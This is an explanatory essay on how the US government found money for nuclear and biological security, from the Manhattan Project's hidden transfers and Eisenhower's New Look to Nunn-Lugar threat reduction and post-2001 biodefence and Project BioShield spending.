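The US government started its atomic bomb programme with money it already had. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Vannevar Bush (1942), who ran the research office, told Roosevelt's senior advisers that the Chief of Engineers had provided $85 million from construction funds. Bush put the whole cost at around $400 million but warned that nobody could estimate it even approximately. Physicists had recently concluded that an efficient bomb needed about 25 kilograms of explosive material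 instead of 5 to 10, which meant much bigger plants. Bush wanted the President to ask Congress for at least $315 million in early 1943. Until that money arrived, the Chief of Engineers would sign contracts for more than he had, pay them from any funds he controlled and reimburse those funds later. Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*.

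The later money came through two budget headings that did not reveal its purpose. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, named them as the Corps of Engineers' appropriations and "Expediting Production", a fund for speeding up military supplies. Robert Patterson supervised that fund as under secretary of war. When it ran short in February 1945, he asked a House appropriations subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into it. He told the members in closed session that the secret project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and declined to answer several of their questions. They raised no objection, though they did not know what they were approving. The Pentagon still makes transfers with the committees' consent.

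Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, gave a similar account of an earlier switch of surplus construction money. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he said congressional leaders told the other members, "This is all right, don't ask any questions."

Those leaders had learned of the bomb in 1944, when the War Department briefed the Speaker of the House and the two party leaders there in February, and four senior senators in June. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* reports that Congress authorised $800 million that year in an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, though the briefings account for seven. Many more members knew that something large was under way because, as Patterson pointed out, the project employed 120,000 people, and constituents talked. Albert Engel, a Republican on the subcommittee for Army appropriations,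 had heard stories of waste and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson proposed showing him what the Army had spent on land, housing and roads. In May, Engel and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee toured the Tennessee plants. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated war spending, had earlier dropped his own inquiry at the request of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

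It is hard to find anyone who lost funding to the bomb. The Army did take money that Congress had voted for other purposes, but some of it was surplus, and Congress was voting so much for the war that it could replenish any account. Federal spending rose about tenfold between 1940 and 1945, largely through borrowing, and the bomb accounted for less than 1 percent of the cost of the war. The project was thus funded mostly with new money, even though the Army transferred it from other accounts. The bomb competed mainly for people and materials. According to Smyth, Bush and his deputy, James Conant, acknowledged in June 1942 that the project was certain to interfere with other war work and advised starting with the parts that would interfere least.

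The spending continued under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the plants in 1947. Congress funded it openly, though much of its work stayed secret. By 1952 senators on the appropriations committee were worried about how a further expansion would affect total federal spending. In a letter published by the Truman Library (1952), Truman, now President, replied that he shared the concern but that failing to strengthen the country's security "invites disaster". Congress voted nearly $3 billion for the expansion that summer.

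### Eisenhower's New Look

Before the Korean War, Truman divided a small defence budget into roughly equal thirds for the Army, Navy and Air Force. The war more than tripled the total. Dwight Eisenhower, who became President in January 1953, wanted to cut it and keep it low.

His government explained its reasoning that October in a secret policy paper, NSC 162/2. The Soviet threat might last for decades, so the United States needed a defence it could afford for that long. Deficits and high taxes could weaken the economy that the armed forces were there to protect. The United States would therefore rely mainly on the threat of nuclear retaliation against a Soviet attack and expect allies to supply many of the ground troops. In a war, commanders were to regard nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Under the plan that followed, the Army would shrink from 1.5 million soldiers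 to 1 million by 1957 while the Air Force grew. People called the policy the New Look.

An accounting rule made the policy more attractive. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for warheads out of its own appropriation, about $2 billion a year, so their cost did not count against the budget of the service that would use them. This made an Air Force bomber wing look cheaper, compared with an Army division, than it really was.

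The table gives approximate Pentagon spending in billions of dollars, with each service's share of the total in brackets. The remainder went to defence-wide activities. (The fiscal year then began on 1 July.)

| Fiscal year | Army | Navy and Marines | Air Force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 16 (37%) | 12 (27%) | 15 (35%) | 44 |
| 1955 | 9 (25%) | 10 (27%) | 16 (46%) | 36 |
| 1961 | 10 (23%) | 12 (28%) | 20 (46%) | 43 |
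| 1964 | 12 (24%) | 14 (29%) | 20 (41%) | 50 |

The shares exaggerate how much money moved between the services. Between fiscal 1953 and 1955 the Army's spending fell by about $7 billion, but the Air Force's rose by only about $1 billion. Most of the money the Army lost was not given to another service, because the fighting in Korea had ended and Eisenhower was cutting the total budget. A fairer measure is to compare the peacetime years before and after Korea, when the Army's share fell from about a third of the budget to a quarter and the Air Force's rose from about a third to nearly half. This was a real reallocation, and it was rare, since the services' shares have been stable in other periods.

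Eisenhower did this through the ordinary annual budget, setting a spending ceiling and making the services fit their plans under it. Congress mostly went along, and when it objected, it usually wanted more bombers. In 1956 it added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget. Few presidents could have done this as easily, because Eisenhower had commanded the Normandy landings and his critics had to claim to understand war better than he did.

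Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, told congressional committees that the cuts would leave the Army too weak for the commitments the country had made. In his farewell letter to the defence secretary in 1955, he argued that once both sides had plenty of nuclear weapons, neither would gain by using them, and the United States would then need the soldiers it had dismissed. His successor, Maxwell Taylor, made the same argument inside the government for four years, then retired and published it in *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960).

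Meanwhile the Army tried to get nuclear funding too. It bought atomic artillery and missiles and reorganised its divisions for a nuclear battlefield. Some of this was a sincere response to a new kind of war, but nuclear requests were also the only ones likely to succeed. In 1956 the defence secretary limited the Army to missiles with a range of about 200 miles, which left longer-range missiles to the rival services.

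President Kennedy took up Taylor's argument in 1961 and brought him back, first as an adviser and then as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Army grew from 11 combat-ready divisions to 16. Eisenhower had taken money from the Army to strengthen nuclear forces. Kennedy dropped Eisenhower's spending ceiling, which let him rebuild the Army largely with new money and buy more nuclear missiles at the same time. The Army's spending rose by about $2 billion in three years, but its share of defence spending rose by only about one percentage point.

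### What Congress gave for civil defence

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. In January 1951 Truman signed a law giving a new civilian agency, the Federal Civil Defense Administration, the job of preparing the population for an attack. The law authorised federal help with shelters, but it provided no money and left the main responsibility to states and cities.

For fiscal 1951 to 1953 Truman asked for about $1.5 billion for civil defence, and Congress appropriated about $150 million. The money paid for medical stores, training and public information, but not for the shelter programme. Eisenhower asked for much less, a little over $400 million for fiscal 1955 to 1958. Congress appropriated a larger share of his request, about $250 million, which was less than 40 cents a year for each American.

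Legislators gave several reasons. Clarence Cannon, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee for most of these years and had been on the 1945 tour of the Tennessee plants, thought the best protection was a bomber force that could destroy Soviet bases. Others said local governments should pay for local protection. Albert Thomas of Texas, whose subcommittee handled the agency's budget, complained that the agency had no settled plan and could not say what shelters would eventually cost.

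Thomas had a point. The agency first proposed shelters in cities, then favoured evacuation after the hydrogen bomb made those shelters look useless, and returned to shelters when the danger of radioactive fallout became clear. By early 1957 it wanted a national shelter system costing about $32 billion, nearly as much as the Pentagon spent in a year. A legislator could reasonably have refused to start paying for it.

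Congress never had to decide, because Eisenhower did not want the system either. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel he had appointed, recommended spending about $19 billion over five years on missiles and other military measures. It also proposed about $25 billion for fallout shelters, as a lower priority. Eisenhower sped up some of the missile programmes but rejected the shelters.

The confrontation with the Soviet Union over Berlin briefly changed this. In July 1961, Kennedy asked on television for $207.6 million to find and stock fallout shelters, and Congress approved the full amount within weeks. The next year he asked for $695 million and got less than a fifth of it.

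### Air defence and the preference for weapons

From fiscal 1951 to 1961, Congress appropriated about $600 million for civil defence, less than a third of what the Atomic Energy Commission typically spent in one year in the later 1950s. These figures seem to support the common claim that governments will pay for a new technology as a weapon but not for protection from it.

Air defence is the main evidence against that claim. During the same decade the United States and Canada built a chain of radar stations across the Arctic. The US Air Force bought more than a thousand fighters to intercept Soviet bombers, and a network of room-sized computers to direct the fighters. The Army put anti-aircraft missiles around American cities. By the late 1950s these defences cost several billion dollars a year. Stephen Schwartz and colleagues, in *Atomic Audit* (1998), estimated that about a sixth of all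 US spending on nuclear weapons and related programmes from 1940 to 1996 went on defences against attack. Wartime research budgets are further evidence. In 1941 radar research received many times more money than uranium research, and people then valued radar largely for finding enemy aircraft and submarines.

So Congress would pay for protection when it came as military equipment. One explanation is that air defence had manufacturers and armed services to lobby for it, though many Air Force leaders at first opposed spending more on it because they feared it would take money from bombers. Jobs alone cannot explain why air defence got funding more easily than shelters, since a shelter programme would have brought construction work to every congressional district. But the builders who might have won those contracts were scattered and had no existing programme to defend.

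Unlike shelters, air defence also protected the bombers that were supposed to deter an attack, so a legislator who agreed with Cannon could still vote for it. It was also meant to stop some bombs from falling, while a shelter could only help people survive them. Legislators may therefore have been choosing what they thought would work, and the budget figures don't show whether they were doing that or acting on a dislike of protection.

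In August 1961 Kennedy moved most civil defence work into the Pentagon, which partly tests whether control by a civilian agency had been the main obstacle to funding. If it had, the move should have helped. But Thomas's subcommittee kept control of the money, and the large cut came the following year, so the armed services' nominal sponsorship was not enough to secure funding.

Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral and never acquired nuclear weapons, built shelters for a large part of their populations, partly by requiring owners to include them in new buildings. Neither government had a bomber force to offer voters instead of shelters.

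## Securing Soviet nuclear weapons with Pentagon money, 1991 to 2026

In the 1950s Congress funded protection from Soviet bombs mainly in the form of military equipment. In 1991 it agreed to spend military money on helping the Soviet Union secure and destroy its own weapons. The Soviet state had begun to break apart after hard-line officials failed to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev that August, and its nuclear warheads, about 30,000 in all, were spread over several republics. American officials feared that someone would steal or sell one, or that unemployed weapons scientists would go to work for Iraq or North Korea.

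Americans usually call the resulting programme Nunn-Lugar, after its sponsors, senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. The Pentagon has called it Cooperative Threat Reduction since 1993.

### The plan that failed

Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, made the first proposal in August 1991. He wanted to spend $1 billion of the coming year's $291 billion defence bill on food and medicine for the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets* quoted him arguing that the bigger threat was now "chaos in a nation with 30,000 nuclear weapons". Aspin did not say which programmes would lose the money, and the Pentagon opposed the idea at once.

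Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, joined him that autumn. They secretly negotiated a new version with the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and two of President George H. W. Bush's senior advisers. It would have let Bush use up to $1 billion of Pentagon money to provide food and medicine, convert arms factories, and retrain Soviet officers and weapons scientists. The two chairmen surprised the other House and Senate negotiators by inserting it into the defence authorisation bill during talks on the final text.

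The country was in recession, and Democrats had been attacking Bush for travelling abroad while blocking unemployment benefits. Republicans now used the same argument against the Democrats' aid plan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats Warn They May Drop Soviet Aid Package* (1991), Senate Republican leader Bob Dole and others told Cheney that Republicans would vote against the whole defence bill if the plan stayed in. Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, objected that defence firms had laid off thousands of his constituents. In the same month Harris Wofford, another Democrat, unexpectedly won a Senate election in Pennsylvania by stressing domestic needs.

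Aspin and Nunn asked Bush for a public statement of support. The administration would say only that it had "no objection", and on 13 November Nunn withdrew the plan. In the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill*, he described colleagues who agreed with him privately but said their constituents wanted the money spent on Americans. Under the budget law of the time, defence and domestic spending had separate caps, so cancelling the plan did not free any money for unemployment benefits, but this was hard to explain to people who had just lost their jobs.

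### Twelve days in November

On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a narrower proposal by Nunn and Lugar. Dole was among its sponsors, and Dodd and Wofford voted for it.

Researchers helped make the case. A Harvard group that included Ashton Carter, later a defence secretary, had just published a study of what might happen to the Soviet arsenal, and Carter briefed Nunn and Lugar on it. On 21 November the two senators discussed the problem at a breakfast attended by 16 senators. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* credits research funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations with a significant part in convincing the senators, but leaves open how far that research shaped the law itself. The law's findings do repeat, almost word for word, three dangers that Nunn told the Senate the Harvard study had identified. The idea of using Pentagon money, however, was already in Aspin's August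 proposal.

In the Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican, also described a visit by Soviet scientists who wanted technical and financial help to dismantle weapons their government had already agreed to give up. David Boren, speaking for the Intelligence Committee, mentioned "significant warnings" from the intelligence agencies and said he could not give details in public.

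Nunn and Lugar had meanwhile dropped the retraining and factory conversion from their proposal and limited the money to securing and destroying weapons. Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, suggested requiring that Americans be able to verify the destruction, and he became a sponsor. Supporters said repeatedly that this was not foreign aid. Robert Byrd, who chaired the Appropriations Committee and had usually voted against foreign aid, wanted that on the record "so there will be no misunderstanding among my constituents in West Virginia".

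The narrower purpose cannot be the whole explanation, because hours later the Senate voted 87 to 7 to let Bush spend another $200 million on flying food and medicine to Soviet cities. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* put the combined limit at $700 million, most of the sum that had seemed impossible twelve days earlier. The political risk had since fallen. With both parties' leaders in favour, a senator who voted yes had much less to fear from an opponent's advertisement. Dole asked Democrats not to attack Bush for spending money they had voted for, and Al Gore, then a Democratic senator, agreed that such attacks would be unfair.

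### What the law allowed

Congress needed two laws because the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* authorised the programme but provided no money. Byrd pointed out during the debate that only one suitable appropriations bill, a supplemental for natural disasters and the costs of the Gulf War, was left before Congress went home. House and Senate negotiators put the funding in that bill, as section 108 of *H.J.Res. 157* (1991), and reduced the Senate's $500 million to $400 million.

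Section 108 let the Secretary of Defense transfer up to $400 million of existing Pentagon money instead of appropriating new funds. The money could come from the 1992 appropriation for operation and maintenance, which pays for fuel, training, repairs and much else, or from cash in working capital accounts, through which the Pentagon buys supplies and services and then charges its own units for them. The transfer could not diminish the "readiness" of the armed forces, their ability to fight at short notice.

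The authorising act was more specific about readiness. It barred taking money from any activity that the Secretary "determines essential" for readiness, and named training and major equipment repairs as examples. The Secretary decided what else was protected. Fifteen days before committing any money, the President had to tell Congress which account and programme it would come from. The act also barred any spending until the White House budget director had agreed to count it under the defence cap, so the programme could not displace foreign aid or domestic spending.

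Before any republic could receive help, the President had to certify that it was committed to six things, including arms control agreements, human rights and spending its own money on destroying weapons. Joseph Biden, then a senator, thought it illogical to refuse to dismantle missiles because of a human rights dispute. The act also encouraged the President to seek repayment in oil or minerals.

Permission to transfer money was easier to pass than an appropriation. It did not raise total spending, so Nunn could tell colleagues that the money came from the Defense Department and not from domestic programmes. The amount was also small, about 0.14 percent of the defence budget. Congress did not have to name a programme that would lose money, so no contractor or base commander had a reason to object before the vote. Under the law, the Secretary "may" transfer the money, so a doubtful senator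 could vote for it and leave the administration to decide whether to spend any.

### Why the money moved slowly

The same features made the permission hard to use. For every project, Pentagon officials first had to find an office in their own department that could give up the money. But most of the early delay had other causes. The Bush administration thought the programme premature, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. The United States also had to negotiate a legal agreement with each country before starting work there. Russia signed in June 1992, but Ukraine and Kazakhstan did not sign until late 1993. Russia also refused direct American help with dismantling warheads, one of the programme's main purposes.

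*Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992), a July report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that a shortage of funds had not been a problem because there was little to spend them on. In *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1993), Kelley testified for GAO that the Pentagon had committed only about $20 million in 1992. The Pentagon had delivered 250 surplus armoured blankets, used to protect warheads during transport, and six sets of emergency equipment.

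In October 1992 Congress allowed a second transfer of up to $400 million, in section 9110 of the *FY93 Department of Defense Appropriations Act* (1992), and extended the first permission for another year. This time the money could come from anything appropriated to the Pentagon for 1993. Section 9110 listed working capital as a source for a separate $15 million, but not for the $400 million. Congress also began specifying how the money should be used, with at least $10 million for a study of nuclear waste in the Arctic and up to $40 million for converting defence industries.

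The Pentagon's comptroller told the auditors that the first projects had drawn on the Defense Business Operations Fund, the main working capital fund. Taking cash from it did not require cancelling a weapon or an exercise, and the military units that bought from it were unlikely to notice. By 1993 the fund had nothing more to spare, and officials had trouble finding other sources for $310 million of projects because they now had to ask for money that another programme expected to spend.

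GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) reported that the Pentagon lost $212 million of its first permission to transfer funds in September 1993, because it had not moved the money within the two years allowed. Officials blamed delays in reaching agreements and changes to projects. By June 1994 the programme had committed $223 million to contracts and paid out about $50 million. The Congressional Research Service found that after three years the programme had committed $434 million but paid out only around a tenth of the $1.2 billion that Congress had made available.

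Congress had let the Pentagon transfer $800 million, but permission to spend $329 million of it had lapsed by the end of 1994. The Pentagon probably transferred no more than about $470 million. An ordinary appropriation would have met the same delays in Moscow and Kyiv, but officials would not have had to find another Pentagon account to take money from each time a project was ready.

A larger sum of Pentagon money went to the Agency for International Development, the government's foreign aid agency. In the same 1994 report, GAO put this at $979 million, out of about $1.3 billion in other defence money for the former Soviet republics. Savings from a defence budget seldom move to another department.

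### From a transfer to a regular budget

For fiscal 1994 the Clinton administration requested a regular appropriation of $400 million, and Congress approved it. Officials planned to request the same amount every year, although they had not worked out what the remaining tasks would cost. They told the auditors that Congress seemed to find that amount acceptable. The $400 million figure had been chosen in a few days in 1991 as an emergency limit, and it had now become what Wildavsky called the base.

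In fiscal 1996 Congress gave the Pentagon only $300 million of the $371 million it had requested. But it put $70 million in the Energy Department's budget and $33 million in the State Department's for projects that had begun under Nunn-Lugar. The total of $403 million was almost the same as the year before. From 1997 the two departments requested money for their own projects. Energy improved security at buildings that held plutonium and enriched uranium, and State managed grants for former weapons scientists.

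Having three budgets gave the work more chances to grow. In 1996 experts told Congress that security at Russian nuclear sites was crumbling, and Nunn, Lugar and the Republican senator Pete Domenici won an extra $94 million for the Energy Department and the Pentagon. In January 2001 a task force for the Energy Department recommended spending $30 billion over ten years. The new administration of George W. Bush instead cut the department's request for securing Russian nuclear material to $138.8 million. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress restored the programme to around $179 million and added $120 million in an emergency supplemental appropriation. The attacks had not involved nuclear material, but many more people could now imagine a future attack that did.

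GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2003 audit, put the cost of the three departments' programmes at $6.4 billion over a decade. By 2012 the total had passed $13 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. That year Congress authorised about $508 million for the Pentagon's programme, $450 million for Energy's and $75 million for State's. After the two transfers, it is hard to identify anyone who lost money to the Pentagon's programme, which had its own line in each year's budget and made up a small share of the total.

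### The case against the programme

In *The Defense Budget for Defense*, Baker Spring (1995) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation, argued that Nunn-Lugar was foreign aid and belonged in the foreign aid budget. The Senate's defence bill gave Nunn-Lugar $365 million but left out the $553 million needed to keep open the option of buying more B-2 bombers. Spring proposed moving the Nunn-Lugar money to the B-2 option and taking the other $188 million from five smaller items, including mine clearance, weather reconnaissance and Pentagon support for the Atlanta Olympics.

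This proposal was unusually complete for a reallocation because it named every loser and the amount each would lose. The $71 million that Congress withheld from the Pentagon's request that year would have covered about an eighth of the cost of the B-2 option. Spring was also willing to consider restoring Nunn-Lugar in a later foreign aid bill if someone first showed that the recipients had not misused the money. Supporters had good reason to doubt that the program would survive in a foreign aid bill, since Aspin's plan had failed in 1991 because it looked like foreign aid, and the House in particular remained wary of such spending.

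The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, wanted Congress to end the funding. It argued that the programme had achieved very little and had become a Pentagon bureaucracy. It also argued that American help with old weapons let the Russian army spend more of its own money on the war in Chechnya and on new weapons.

The Pentagon gave Russia goods and services, mostly bought from American contractors, rather than cash. That made the aid harder to steal, but it does not answer Cato's argument. If Russia would have bought a crane to cut up missiles anyway, a free crane lets it spend that money on something else. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on what each country would have done without help.

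The critics had a strong case on Russian missiles. The auditors found in 1994 that Russia had been dismantling launchers for decades and could meet its obligations under START I, the 1991 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, without American aid. Programme officials had told Congress that it could not. They later conceded the point, but argued that aid would speed up the dismantling and would be needed for the next treaty.

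The case was much weaker for Ukraine, which lacked the equipment to destroy the missiles on its territory. It was also weak for Russia's 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons, because American officials expected Russia to make paying for their destruction a low priority. Yet in fiscal 2000 and 2001 Congress refused to fund building a plant in Russia to destroy them. The House committee responsible had called the weapons more of an environmental problem than a threat to the United States. Congress later provided $200.3 million for the plant for 2004.

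The auditors also questioned whether the Pentagon knew what happened to the aid. By late 1994 the Pentagon had not begun to audit how recipients used the aid. Congress then required a detailed account. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) found that the Pentagon's report was dated 5 January but came out on 31 May, contained an outdated list of deliveries, and omitted the condition of the equipment. The auditors warned that some scientists with grants from a research centre in Moscow might still be working part-time on weapons. The State Department disputed the conclusion that the grants were failing.

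Hank Brown, a Republican and one of the eight senators who had voted no, requested an early audit, which GAO published as *Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1993). Over the following years, Congress responded to the programme's critics by barring spending on housing for Russian officers, environmental clean-up, job training and the conversion of arms factories.

### Weapons destroyed

By 2016 the programme had deactivated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroyed 155 bombers, 33 submarines, some 3,600 missiles and launchers, and over 4,000 metric tons of chemical weapons. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had inherited what would have been the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals. All three had sent their last warheads to Russia by the end of 1996.

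These totals overstate the programme's effect, since they include weapons that Russia would have destroyed without help. The effect is clearer in Ukraine, where the United States planned to pay more than 70 percent of the cost of dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers. That offer, together with promises of security and of fuel for power stations, helped persuade a reluctant government to give them up. Preventing theft was one of the main reasons for acting in 1991, but nobody knows how many warheads would have been stolen without the programme.

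William Perry, Clinton's second defence secretary, called the programme "defense by other means". Even on cautious assumptions, it compares well with buying weapons. The three departments spent a little over $13 billion in twenty years, while the Air Force's 21 B-2 bombers cost about $45 billion to develop and build.

### After Russia withdrew

In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew its agreement with the Pentagon, and the agreement expired in June 2013. Russian officials said the country could now pay for the work itself. They also disliked the terms, which exempted American contractors from liability for accidents. A narrower agreement let some work on nuclear materials continue but ended the Pentagon's work on Russian missiles and chemical weapons. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and that December it told the United States that it would end most of the remaining cooperation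 on securing nuclear material.

By then Congress had allowed the Pentagon's programme to work beyond the former Soviet Union. In 2014 the programme helped destroy Syria's chemical weapons, and it increasingly paid other countries to secure laboratories and watch for dangerous diseases. Its spending reached $581.5 million in 2014, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year 2016 Budget Estimates* (2015), then fell to $365.1 million in 2015. Adjusted for inflation, the 2015 budget was a little over half the 1994 budget of $400 million.

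The programme still exists, although the first transfers had to take place within two years. In May, the Office of Management and Budget (2026) approved a schedule that shows a separate Cooperative Threat Reduction Account. The account includes money from the February 2026 appropriations law that remains available until 2028. The stopgap law for fiscal 2027 allows the programme to continue at its 2026 level.

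The administration included the Pentagon program again in its request for 2027. The Department of War's (the Defense Department until 2025) *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* lists it last of nine categories of work with foreign countries, after humanitarian assistance and support for partner forces. The Energy Department's work has grown much larger and now covers far more than the former Soviet Union. For 2027, the department requested $2.39 billion to prevent nuclear proliferation and terrorism and $27.44 billion for American warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*.

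## Biological defence after the 2001 anthrax letters

By the time the Pentagon's threat reduction programme began paying other countries to guard against dangerous diseases, the United States was already spending far more on the same danger at home. In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died and another 17 fell ill. Anthrax does not pass from person to person, but officials now had to consider an attack with a disease that does, such as smallpox.

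### How much of the money was new

Most of the money went to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). According to HHS's *Bioterror Funding Provides Blueprint to Build a Strong New Public Health Infrastructure* (2002), the department's bioterrorism budget rose from $296 million in fiscal 2001 to $2.9 billion in 2002. That included $940 million for the public health network, most of it run by states and cities, and $645 million for a national stockpile of medicines. Another $512 million bought smallpox vaccine, twice as much as the department spent on research. Smallpox had disappeared in the 1970s and played no part in the attacks, so legislators were preparing for more than a repeat of them.

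The Congressional Research Service (2002) traced the money to the department's regular appropriation and a $20 billion emergency package. This package was the second half of the $40 billion that Congress had voted just after 11 September. President Bush threatened to veto anything above that total, so legislators could increase some of his proposals only by cutting others. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Terrorism* reports that they roughly doubled what Bush had proposed for bioterrorism, law enforcement and infrastructure security. They cut the $7.3 billion he had proposed for defence by more than half. The Pentagon had not yet received this money, and its regular budget was growing, so it did not have to cancel anything.

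The table shows the government's civilian biodefence spending in millions of dollars. It uses figures from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) but leaves out the Defense Department, whose programmes mostly protect troops. Project BioShield was a fund for buying vaccines and drugs.

| Fiscal year | Annual programmes | Project BioShield | Total |
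|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 593 | 0 | 593 |
| 2002 | 3,924 | 0 | 3,924 |
| 2003 | 4,551 | 0 | 4,551 |
| 2004 | 5,075 | 885 | 5,960 |
| 2005 | 5,705 | 2,469 | 8,174 |

The 2001 figure includes $175 million for the Postal Service, probably emergency money for dealing with the letters. Without it, the government was spending about $420 million a year. At that rate it would have spent $1.7 billion from 2002 to 2005, but it provided $22.6 billion. Almost all of the extra $21 billion seems to have been new money, because it is hard to find a programme that Congress cut to provide it, and the government was borrowing heavily by 2003.

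Much of this spending also had other uses. Figures in Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013) imply that only about a quarter of civilian biodefence money from 2001 to 2005 went to programmes with no other purpose, and more than half of that quarter was the BioShield fund. The other three-quarters or so paid for things like hospital planning and basic research on infection, which also help in an ordinary epidemic. These wider benefits probably made the spending easier to defend once the fear of anthrax had faded.

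HHS requested $4.1 billion for biodefence in 2014, about what it had received in 2003, though inflation had cut the value of that sum by about a fifth. The parts of the budget that paid for staff and training fell further. Sell and Watson found that the 2014 request for state and local preparedness was 30 percent below the 2002 level, and the request for hospital preparedness was 46 percent below the 2006 level.

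### The microbiologists' complaint

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which funds most federal research on germs, had a biodefence budget of $42 million in 2001 and $1.66 billion in 2005. It nearly lost control of biodefence research in 2002, when the Bush administration planned to give $1.7 billion of NIAID funding to the new Department of Homeland Security. Russo reported in *Biodefense funding struggle* that scientific societies lobbied against giving the new department so much control over research. NIAID ended up running the programme.

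Many microbiologists still thought their field had lost out. In March 2005, *Science* published an open letter to Elias Zerhouni, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NIAID's parent agency. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter, and 758 scientists who received or reviewed NIH grants signed it. According to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2005), the signatories believed that research on a handful of bioweapons agents was taking money from more important problems, such as tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia.

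The letter compared grants awarded from 1996 to 2000 with those awarded from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned the main bioweapons agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants for harmless "model" microbes, which scientists use to learn how bacteria work, fell 41 percent, from 490 to 289. Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell 27 percent, from 627 to 457.

NIAID replied within two weeks in its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). It pointed out that the original letter had counted grants from only four review panels, when by 2004 thirty panels were handling NIAID's applications in bacterial physiology. The second period in the original letter's comparison was also eight months shorter than the first. Correcting for that alone, by comparing grants per year, reduces the fall in grants to about 32 percent for model microbes and about 16 percent for other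 disease-causing microbes. A decline remains, so NIAID's case depends more on the missing panels.

NIAID's budget figures are stronger evidence. Its spending on everything except biodefence rose from $1.74 billion in 2000 to $2.65 billion in 2005, about as fast as the rest of the NIH budget. Tuberculosis research more than doubled between 2000 and 2004, partly with biodefence money, because NIAID counted drug-resistant tuberculosis as a possible weapon. Part of the increase in biodefence spending was relabelling, because NIAID had moved existing studies of anthrax and plague out of its general microbiology budget. This freed money in that budget for grants on other germs.

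The institute also argued that NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003 without the biodefence programme, because the administration had already decided to spend the money and would have given it to another agency. The Homeland Security plan makes this plausible for 2003, but later years are harder to judge. Growth in the rest of the NIH budget slowed from 9.7 percent in 2003 to 1.8 percent in 2005, after Congress finished a planned doubling of the agency's budget. Congress might have given the rest of NIH more if it had not just given the agency so much for biodefence, but nobody can show that.

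The signatories had a stronger case that biodefence was drawing researchers away from other fields than that it was drawing money away. NIAID supported 3,478 research grants outside biodefence in 2003 and expected to support 3,280 in 2005, a fall it attributed to the rising cost of each grant. Over the same two years, its biodefence grants rose from 491 to 887. When asked whether researchers were leaving other fields, NIAID answered that scientists always move towards new questions.

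Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of NIH's own scientists joined the criticism and that Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers. NIAID did not change course, and its planned biodefence budget for 2006 was slightly larger than its 2005 budget.

### A promise to buy

Drug companies had little reason to develop anthrax or smallpox treatments because nobody would buy them in an ordinary year. The government was the only likely customer, and a company could spend years on a drug without knowing whether Congress would pay for it. President George W. Bush proposed Project BioShield in 2003 to address this problem. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains how the program worked.

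In the Homeland Security appropriation for 2004, Congress set aside $5.593 billion for ten years of drug purchases. HHS could commit $3.418 billion from 2004 to 2008, and the rest, plus any uncommitted money from the first period, from 2009 to 2013. Under the Project BioShield Act of July 2004, the Department of Homeland Security first had to find that a germ, chemical or radioactive material was a serious threat to national security. With that department's agreement and the President's approval, HHS could sign a contract for a drug up to eight years before it expected delivery. The drug did not yet need a licence, but there had to be good evidence that it would qualify for one within eight years.

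At first HHS could pay only when a company delivered a substantial part of the order. This protected taxpayers if a drug failed, but the company had to finance all the testing itself. The act also barred HHS from using the fund for research grants or administration.

By the end of 2012 HHS had committed $2.6 billion:

| Threat | Main purchases | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 29 million doses of the existing vaccine; two treatments | 1,169 |
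| Smallpox | 20 million doses of a new vaccine; 1.7 million doses of a drug | 938 |
| Botulism | 200,000 doses of antitoxin | 476 |
| Radiation | Potassium iodide for children; two treatments for swallowed or inhaled particles | 40 |

Potassium iodide cost less than $4 a dose, the smallpox drug about $255, and one of the anthrax treatments more than $5,000.

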